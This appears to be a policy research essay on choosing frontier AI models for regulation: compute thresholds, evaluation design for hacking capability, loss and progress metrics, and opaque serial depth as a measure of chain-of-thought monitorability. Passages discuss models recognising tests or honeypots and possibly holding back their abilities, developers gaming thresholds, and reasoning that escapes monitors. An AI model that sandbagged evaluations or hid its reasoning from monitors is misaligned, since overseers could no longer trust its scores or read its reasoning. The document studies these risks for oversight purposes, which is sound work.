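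California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A federal order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 also used 10²⁶ FLOP, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

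### Counting the operations

For a dense transformer, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of parameters active per token, and for a looped model the estimate has to include the number of loops.

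The three models in this table are invented. Each trains on 20 trillion tokens.

| Design | Total parameters | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 91.3 billion | 6 × 91.3 billion × 20 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Mixture of experts, 11.4 billion active | 91.3 billion | 6 × 11.4 billion × 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Looped, all layers run eight times | 11.4 billion | 8 × 6 × 11.4 billion × 20 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

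The dense and looped models are over the EU threshold, and the mixture-of-experts model is well under it. All three are far below the US threshold. A dense model trained on the same amount of text would need about 833 billion parameters to reach it.

Looping adds compute without adding parameters, so a developer who applied the short formula to the looped model without counting the loops would report an eighth of its true training compute. The Commission offers that formula only for some large dense models. Its general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, works for all three designs.

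The mixture of experts in the table is the same size as the dense model and used an eighth of the training compute, but neither comparison measures their relative danger. The dense model applies all its parameters to every token, so with the same training text it would probably be more capable, and training compute may well rank the two correctly. But developers build mixtures of experts because they usually get more capability from each operation. If a mixture of experts needed only a third of the compute to reach the same capability, one trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would match a dense model at the EU threshold yet fall outside the presumption. The one in the table would need about 146 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Looped models could also fall outside the presumption if they too need less compute, as the studies that Kahn mentions suggest.

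### How capability separates from training compute

Training compute has predicted fairly well what language models can do. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, attributes this to their shared transformer architecture, since most of them differ mainly in size and amount of training data. New architectures weaken the relationship, and so do several changes that don't alter the architecture.

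Better training methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about fourfold a year, through both better algorithms and cheaper hardware. If algorithms alone halved the compute needed each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026.

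Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, therefore propose that regulators review the threshold regularly. Whether a review should raise or lower it is less clear. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so there is a case for raising the threshold as those models improve. But a regulator who worries about a specific danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, has reason to lower it, because models that can give such help become cheaper to train every year and remain just as dangerous when the leading models are far more capable.

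Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, separates the two further. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the compute that produced any private training text, including text it threw away, but not the compute that trained the larger model. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a dense model of 20 billion parameters on them:

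- Writing the text: 2 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training the small model: 6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total is about half the EU threshold, although much of the small model's ability comes from a model trained with five times the threshold. The developer could also leave out the first item if it published the text, because the Commission considers published synthetic data too hard to distinguish from other public data. The guidelines are stricter about copied parameters. A developer who merges existing models, or starts from their weights, has to add the compute used to train them.

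A rule that counts only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, misses the compute used in reinforcement learning. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give pre-training compute as their example of how a proxy can go wrong. The EU and California reduce this problem by counting later training as well. However, a computing operation spent practising hacking tasks may add far more hacking ability than one spent predicting web pages, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The total is also harder to forecast if the developer decides how much reinforcement learning to do only after seeing how the model performs.

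Tools can add capability without further training. A model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry it out once someone connects it to a computer and gives it a memory that lasts between sessions. Ansari argues that in such cases the capability lies as much in the surrounding software as in the model.

### Compute at the time of use

A model can also do better by writing a longer chain of thought, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. The computing power that this takes is called inference compute. Ord gives a rule of thumb for converting it into training compute, with both in powers of ten:

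effective power of ten = power of ten of training compute + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference compute

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the exponent of its equivalent training compute is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ord concludes that the model might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. It would then perform like a model above both the European and American thresholds, even though its actual training compute is far below them.

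The 0.7 is a compromise. Ord cites research in which the exchange rate was between about 0.5 and 1, which would put the answer anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. The gain also depends on the task, and is largest where results can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and where a person would need a long time. Breaking into a computer fits both descriptions, because the attacker can see whether it worked. Designing a pathogen fits less well, since checking the result takes laboratory work. Many methods also stop improving beyond a certain amount of inference, though developers keep raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

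Cost also limits the danger, because at 10,000 times the usual price, most criminals would use such a model only against very valuable targets. A cheaper design weakens this protection. The mixture of experts in the table needs about an eighth of the dense model's computation per token, so a user can generate eight times as many tokens for the same money (leaving aside the cost of memory). By Ord's rule, this has the same effect as about 4.3 times as much training compute. The mixture of experts would then perform as if it had been trained with 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the gap to the dense model would shrink from eightfold to less than twofold.

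A threshold that included inference compute would be hard to apply. Osogami points out that it is often unclear what counts as one run. An agent may save its results for later or use another agent's results. Several people may run the same agent on the same problem without knowing of each other, and a user who wanted 10,000 times the usual compute could spread the work over 100 accounts. Agents that keep learning while they work make it hard to separate inference from training. In addition, researchers have studied only some of the ways to use inference compute, so nobody could say what amount is equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

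Cloud companies could meter how much computation each customer uses, but Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring a training run. Nobody can meter the use of models that people download and run on their own machines.

Ord raises a more basic objection. A training threshold is meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. If the threshold also includes inference, the result depends on how each person uses the model, so the developer couldn't tell before release whether its model would exceed the threshold. As a possible fix, Ord suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and perhaps a lower one of 10²⁴ for models trained to make good use of long inference. A regulator could apply both from training records alone. But most leading models now have that kind of training, so in practice the threshold would fall to about 10²⁴ for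 nearly all of them, and the mixture-of-experts model in the table would exceed it.

Ansari instead proposes keeping the training threshold as a first screen and regulating use directly. The taxonomy in *Beyond Training* covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring how people use models, verifying what a provider is running, and enforcing limits. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in production, though that technology may not withstand an attacker. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the models itself, and further training can remove limits built into a model. The readiness ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

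### Why regulators still use training compute

Developers can forecast training compute, so a regulator has time to prepare tests before the model exists. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators when they commit the resources for pre-training.

Training compute is also fairly easy to check, because a second calculation uses the hardware instead of the architecture:

C = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

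Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed. They would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company that had used all of them on one model for three months could not plausibly claim to be under the threshold, and a regulator could compare its account with a cloud provider's records.

There is more room for dispute when a model's training compute is close to the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so the developer of the dense model in the table, whose true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could in good faith report 0.85 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold. Choices about what to count can change the total much more, as with the distilled model. Neither problem makes much difference for a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Osogami puts at about 4 × 10²⁵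 FLOP.

Defenders also argue that an imperfect measure is good enough for selecting models to study. Koessler and colleagues support compute thresholds for this purpose but would not use one to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The EU's threshold goes somewhat further, since the full set of duties applies as soon as a model crosses it. But none of those duties is a ban, and the developer can ask the Commission to reclassify the model.

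When a compute threshold misclassifies a model, the mistake is easier to correct if the model is harmless and above the threshold than if it is dangerous and below it. The developer in the first case has a strong incentive to tell the Commission, while the developer in the second has much less, so someone else has to notice. A regulator could allow for this by setting the threshold low, starting with a cheap examination such as a few days of automated tests, and imposing the full duties only on models that score highly on them.

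### Other ways to choose

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the EU's compute thresholds for departing from technological neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't favour one technology over another. The table of three models supports this criticism, since the same amount of training compute can mean different things for different designs. But any replacement for the thresholds would also miss some dangerous models.

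| Screening rule | When the regulator can know the result | Effect of a more efficient design | Dangerous models it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Lowers the figure | Distilled models, and weaker models with powerful tools |
| Company revenue | Once a year | None directly | Models from start-ups, or given away free |
| Development spending | Roughly, before training | Lowers the figure | Cheap imitations of expensive models |
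| Benchmark scores | After training | None, if the test is fair to each design | Specialised models, and models that hide their ability |
| Degree of autonomy | When someone sets up an agent | None directly | Chatbots that give dangerous advice |

Revenue and spending are convenient measures because companies already keep accounts. Brundage and colleagues add that companies can predict whether a rule based on these measures will apply to them. Revenue mostly shows whether a company can afford safety work. California and New York use it to spare small firms, which is reasonable, but a small firm with a dangerous model then escapes the main duties. Spending can include things that a FLOP count leaves out, such as buying data and running failed experiments, but a fall in chip prices would put a model below the limit without making it any safer.

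Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier systems by performance, counting those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. A mixture-of-experts model that does well with little compute would qualify. However, the number of systems that qualify depends on the pace of progress, whatever the danger of each. Few qualify when progress is slow, because last year's best score is close to this year's, and many qualify when it is fast. A specialised biology model might also be dangerous despite poor general scores, so they suggest separate thresholds for particular risks. Scores also depend on how long the tester lets a model work.

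Osogami would regulate agents by how many actions they take in a row without human involvement, however they were built. In the simplest version, if sequences of up to 99 actions are known to carry very low risk, an agent may take 100. The agent's software can record each action, so nobody needs to look inside the model. Osogami assumes that every action is harmless by itself, because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones. That is hard to believe of an agent that can run code, since one action may start a program that does thousands of things. The rule also doesn't cover misuse that takes only a single answer, such as instructions for making a pathogen. It would be more useful as an additional rule for agents than as a replacement for training compute.

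A regulator could combine these measures by examining any model that meets at least one of several conditions, such as 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a high score on a hacking test, or a very large number of users. The AI Act comes close to this, because the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. But the Commission has to find these models itself, whereas a published list of conditions would oblige developers to report them. More conditions would also produce more false alarms, which are tolerable only if the first examination takes few resources.

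## Testing capability on equal terms across different systems

Examiners test the models that a screening rule picks out. A model's score depends partly on the tools, instructions, attempts and budget that the testers allow. Anterola and colleagues give an example from CyberGym, which tests whether models can exploit real software flaws. The best result they list on its full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%, yet GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset in OpenAI's own testing software. A threshold of "50% on CyberGym" would mean little unless it specified the tasks and the testing software.

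Results can also change while the model's name stays the same. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the 32-step simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use as their capability indicator. The attacker starts inside a small company network with no defenders. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. A later report, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

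Some of that change may be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their success counts over ten attempts each would differ by three or more about 26% of the time. But the newer version is probably better, because it also completed a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed.

### What testers have to fix

Before comparing two systems, testers need to settle:

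- the exact version of each model, and any setting that changes how much it computes, such as its reasoning effort or number of loops;
- the tools and surrounding software, including internet access and whether the model can start copies of itself;
- the instructions, any hints, and whether safeguards that make the model refuse are switched on;
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is the share that succeed or the chance that at least one does;
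- the budget for each attempt, and what happens when it runs out;
- how the grader decides that an attempt succeeded.

How testers count attempts can affect the reported result as much as the model does. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so two testers could correctly report 10% and 65% for the same system.

Testing systems on equal terms can mean giving them different settings. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) compared 19 models on mathematics and science questions, using common prompt templates and allowing one attempt per question. But they let reasoning models choose tokens with some randomness, which helps them explore, and had ordinary models always choose the most likely token. They also treated the low, medium and high reasoning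 settings of one model as three separate entries. They used the same rule to choose settings for every model, which is often fairer than making every design use settings that suit only one.

### Equal tokens, money or time

The easiest budget to set is a number of tokens. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare models over time. A token budget works well enough for comparing models that reason in similar ways, but not for comparing a model that reasons in text with one that reasons internally.

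Suppose Model A uses 40 million tokens to carry out an attack, 32 million of them for written reasoning. Model B carries out the same attack without written reasoning, so it uses only 8 million tokens, but each takes eight times as much computation. If each of A's tokens takes one unit of computation, A uses 40 million units and B uses 64 million.

| Limit per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
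| 20 million tokens | Runs out | Succeeds |
| 50 million units of computation | Succeeds | Runs out |

B looks more dangerous than A under the token limit but less dangerous under the computation limit. Token limits can also be unfair between two text reasoners, because developers split text into tokens differently. Testers should also say whether the limit covers text that the model reads, such as the output of commands it runs.

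Counting computation requires some knowledge of the architecture. Prucs and colleagues start with the usual two operations per active parameter for each token, then add the computation used by attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length. Some newer designs replace attention with layers whose computation grows only in proportion to length, which gives them an advantage on long tasks. Mixtures of experts generally gave the most accuracy for a given amount of computation because they could produce longer reasoning with it, an advantage that a token limit would hide.

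Money is a better common unit for most criminals, who care what an attack costs, not how the model uses computation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines the "expenditure horizon" as the amount of spending at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. This spending includes the cost of running the model, computing for experiments and human labour (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had horizons from $0 to $3,300.

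Prices change, however, so a discount would raise a model's score without making it more capable. METR's estimate of the human cost is also very uncertain. It comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each improvement.

Giving each system equal time matters when defenders may notice an attack and respond. How much a system can do in that time depends heavily on the hardware and on how many copies run at once, so a tester has to fix both. A text diffusion model that revises a whole block at once might have an advantage under a time limit but a disadvantage under a limit on computation.

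To show that a model can't do something, a developer needs to know the model's best achievable performance, but tests can only give a lower bound on it. On AISI's 32-step attack, models were still improving at 100 million tokens, the budget at which Folkerts and colleagues measured the gain of up to 59%. Prucs and colleagues, however, found that accuracy levelled off on their questions, at a point that depended on the difficulty. Whether testers can reach a model's best score therefore depends on the task. AISI adds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a fixed cap understates the newest models' performance most.

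A sensible approach would be to plot success at several budgets. The threshold would apply at the amount that attackers in the risk model could plausibly spend, and the tester would also run the system at one larger budget to see whether performance is still rising.

### How many attempts are enough

Anterola and colleagues collected results on the 32-step attack from Folkerts and colleagues, AISI and OpenAI. The last column of this table shows the range of true success rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence, calculated with the standard Clopper–Pearson method.

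| Model | Completed attacks | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Anterola and colleagues list the true success rate of the two Claude Opus models and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but ten or fifteen failures are too few to establish that. The number of steps completed adds some information. Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so the newer model got closer to finishing, although neither completed all 32 in any attempt.

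Their trigger for stronger safeguards is a completion rate reliably above zero, meaning that the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson range is above zero in tests with 100 million tokens, fixed testing software and a number of attempts chosen in advance. A single success meets this condition, because the lower end is zero only when every attempt fails. One success in ten attempts raises it to about 0.25%, and one in a million would also put it above zero.

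That makes the number of attempts very important, and Anterola and colleagues don't specify it. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it completes none of n independent attempts and so escapes the trigger is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a true rate of 5% and ten attempts, this is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

| Attempts | Escapes with a true rate of 1% | Escapes with a true rate of 5% | Escapes with a true rate of 20% |
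|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 59 | 55% | 5% | Almost never |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | Almost never |

A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would run as few attempts as the rule allowed. A cautious developer that ran 100 attempts would be more likely to trigger it, and could do so with a model that succeeds, on average, only once in 200 attempts.

Anterola and colleagues prefer their rule to a fixed success rate because people would argue over any rate, while nobody can dispute that a first completion is new. That's a fair point about the first model to complete the attack, but a rule for later models has to distinguish a fluke from a dependable ability, so it needs two success rates and an acceptable chance of error for each.

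Suppose a regulator decides that a model with a true success rate of 20% needs stronger safeguards and one with a rate of 5% doesn't. It wants to miss the 20% model at most 5% of the time and wrongly flag the 5% model at most 10% of the time. Running 44 attempts and acting on five or more successes meets both limits, with a 4.4% chance of missing the 20% model and a 6.7% chance of flagging the 5% model. If the rates that matter are 5% and 1%, meeting the same error limits takes 153 attempts and a threshold of four successes. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is about 15 billion tokens. Testers can stop once they reach the required number of successes, because further attempts can't change the result.

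These figures depend on the attempts being independent and the simulated network resembling others. Running the same attack 153 times measures how reliably a model breaks into that one network. Spreading the attempts over many networks would be better, though AISI had only two.

### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Even a well-designed trigger stops being useful when nearly every new model exceeds it. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the newest models can handle. The cap keeps scores different enough to compare models, but it understates their full ability. Capped scores are therefore acceptable for following a trend, but it is unsafe to use them to show that a model is below a limit.

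Models may also recognise that they're in a test. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, describes a study in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task was a "honeypot", a deliberate temptation to misbehave.

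A model that can recognize a test could behave differently in it, but this doesn't show that the model hides its abilities. To look for hidden abilities, testers can compare scores on obviously artificial and more realistic versions of the same task. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks, since a sudden jump in its score would suggest that the model had been holding back. If a model reasons in text, they can count how often its reasoning mentions a test. A count of zero is much less reassuring for a model that writes no reasoning, so this metric doesn't work equally well across designs.

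Anterola and colleagues found no cybersecurity test that fully meets Murray and colleagues' criteria for an indicator. The best models solve about 93% of Cybench, a popular set of hacking puzzles, which leaves little room for higher scores. The 32-step attack is more realistic, but nobody outside AISI had replicated it when Anterola and colleagues wrote. BountyBench still had plenty of room for higher scores but covered only one phase of an attack.

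Another criterion for a threshold that covers many designs is that the score should depend on what the system achieves. In a test of hacking ability, for example, a grader can treat every architecture alike by checking whether the system broke into the network. If the grader marked the written attack plan instead, a model that broke in without writing one would fail.

### Measures of general progress

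Tests of specific dangers go out of date quickly and miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Some researchers therefore propose limits based on measures of general progress. These measures seem design-neutral because they don't refer to a model's layers or parameters, but each relies on assumptions.

| Measure | Architecture | Text encoding | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks completed | The system can attempt the tasks | None, unless the budget is in tokens | The tasks resemble real work, and the human times are accurate |
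| Pretraining loss | The model gives a probability for each token | The same tokens, or a conversion to bytes | The same text, which no model has trained on |
| Rate of progress | The system can take the tests in the index | Depends on those tests | A point on the index means the same at every level |

### How long a task a model can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Analysts record the model's success on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve, and find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen probability. AISI does the same for hacking tasks. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, capped at 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

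The time a person takes to do a task is an attractive unit because it doesn't depend on the model's design. It is less meaningful for a car's perception component, since a person recognises a pedestrian in a fraction of a second. Even for language models, the measurement depends on knowing how long people take. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

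Time-horizon estimates are least certain for the most capable models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimates rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR with too few that it couldn't solve. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months. At that pace, an increase from 5 to 66 hours would take more than 15 months. A regulator who set a 24-hour limit couldn't have told whether the model exceeded it.

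Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work, where goals are messy and success is harder to judge. It cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of task completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's own work supports part of this argument, finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known automated test.

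The objection is stronger for a limit on AI's ability to replace office workers than for a limit on its ability to hack, because success at hacking is easy to check. But AISI's simulated networks lacked the defenders that real companies have.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a measure that doesn't need tasks at all. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the loss is

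−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

and the score is the average over the text. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69 on that token. OpenAI reports scores on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 about 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

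OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68. It wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring and understanding AI, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Unlike training compute, loss reflects the gains from a more efficient architecture.

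Comparing models by their loss per token is fair only if they use the same tokens and text. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage of 4,000 bytes, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a loss of 0.8 nats per token, the second has a loss of 1.0, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens gives both about 0.29 bits per byte. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Microsoft measured one of its models at 0.819 on OpenAI's text. That score was comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokens and OpenAI gave it access to the text. Microsoft suggested bits per byte for comparisons with other companies.

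The text also has to stay secret, or developers could train on it. An independent body could hold the text and test every developer's models. Even so, a developer could lower its score on code by training on more code. A specialised biology model might also score badly and still be dangerous.

Some designs don't fit the definition. A text diffusion model revises many tokens together, so researchers can usually calculate only a bound on the probability it assigns to a passage. A looped model has a well-defined loss, but testers need to keep the number of loops constant because it can change the score.

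The largest gap in a limit based on loss is that it doesn't account for what happens after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its loss. Thezvi notes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though OpenAI's models improved enormously. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss could have missed most of that progress.

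Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If it were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. The same reduction in loss may therefore reflect different gains in capability, depending on where it starts.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, notes that Anthropic has published loss scores too, and links to its discussion of the disadvantages of loss as a pacing measure. The same post collects evidence that lower loss goes with more ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that some changes of architecture also increase this ability, so two designs with the same loss may not be equally easy to monitor. Loss is most useful for following one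 developer's models over time and deciding when to examine them again, before post-training adds abilities that it can't detect.

### The speed of progress as a trigger

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues suggest a limit on how fast models improve rather than on what any one model can do. They chose it because nobody can yet trace how such automation would lead to particular harms. The limit applies when a model causes progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

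The rule is meant to reconcile company policies. OpenAI's policy refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's refers to twice the expected rate, which Anterola and colleagues read as an average over a year. If "several" means three, both imply 12 extra months of progress, because OpenAI's adds four extra months of progress in each of 3 months and Anthropic's adds one in each of 12.

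To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's version gave Mythos Preview 161 points and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, 145. The earlier trend comes from two Claude models that scored 122 and 138, released 357 days apart:

- Recent rate: (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year.
- Earlier trend: (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year.

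Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before, well below five times. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a document and warn that they are imprecise. If each of the four scores were off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4.

The choice of benchmarks adds uncertainty. Anthropic's index isn't directly comparable with the public one from Epoch AI, a research organisation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, and that mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the top end. A new architecture that was especially good at mathematics could seem to accelerate progress on one index but not the other.

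A change in how developers build models can also speed up progress, even if AI automates none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress is worrying whatever its cause, because it gives society less time to prepare. That justifies using the trigger to require more safeguards, but not treating it as evidence that AI is doing the research.

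A more serious flaw in the five-times rule is that a developer whose models improved four times as fast as the trend for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress and never trigger it. Counting the accumulated extra progress would fix this. For example, the rule could require a developer to act whenever its models gained 12 extra months of progress within a year, however evenly the gain was spread.

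The two rules give different results for Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with AI probably responsible for most of the speed-up. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A year at twice the earlier rate adds exactly 12 months of progress, so the accumulated rule would apply at METR's central estimate. It wouldn't apply at 1.3 times, which adds fewer than four months. The five-times rule wouldn't apply anywhere in the range.

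The answer also depends on whether the evaluator includes the company's unreleased models. According to thezvi, recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. An outsider who saw only public releases would calculate a lower rate, and a company could lower it further by delaying a release. METR had access to internal scores, but Anthropic redacted much of the report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

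## Measuring how much a model can reason without writing it down

A monitor that reads the chain of thought is useful only if the model puts its reasoning there. Researchers can calculate from a model's architecture how much reasoning it could do without writing it down, or they can test how much it actually does and how often a monitor misses something. The calculation is a clear example of a safety metric that depends on architecture.

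### Why a standard transformer has to write

In a standard transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token that the model writes and then reads. Leading models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. If a problem needs more sequential steps than those layers can perform, the model has to do some of the work through its chain of thought.

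The steps have to be "in a row" because a transformer can do many operations at the same time. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds if each round adds the remaining numbers in pairs. Predicting what a long computer program will do is harder to split up because each instruction may depend on the result of the one before. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI organisations, argued on these grounds that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. It also warned that the ability to monitor this reasoning may be fragile.

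Looped models and continuous latent reasoning models avoid this bottleneck, because they feed their internal state back without turning it into text.

### The longest unreadable path

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth. They treat a model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. They mark the points where people can read the intermediate result, which in a standard transformer are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path between readable points, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function.

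Using the shallowest circuit keeps the result from depending on how inefficiently someone programmed the model. The circuit must also be of reasonable size, because otherwise a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four neurons each, and puts out one number. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds, so the depth is:

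- First hidden layer: multiply (1) and apply the ReLU (1), which makes 2.
- Second hidden layer: multiply (1), add four products (2) and apply the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- Output: multiply (1) and add four products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations altogether, but most of them happen side by side.

The same counting gives these results for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

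| Model | Layers | Depth | Depth at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because depth depends mainly on the number of layers. Doubling the text length has little effect, adding between 8 and 20 to the depth.

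### Depth in other designs

The next table shows how depth grows in each design, leaving out constant factors. L is the number of layers, D is the width of the internal state (how many numbers it contains), and T is the number of tokens.

| Design | Growth of depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Looped model that runs all its layers k times | k × L × (log T + log D) |
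| Continuous latent reasoning with R steps | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion, if people can read the drafts | The same as one pass through the network |
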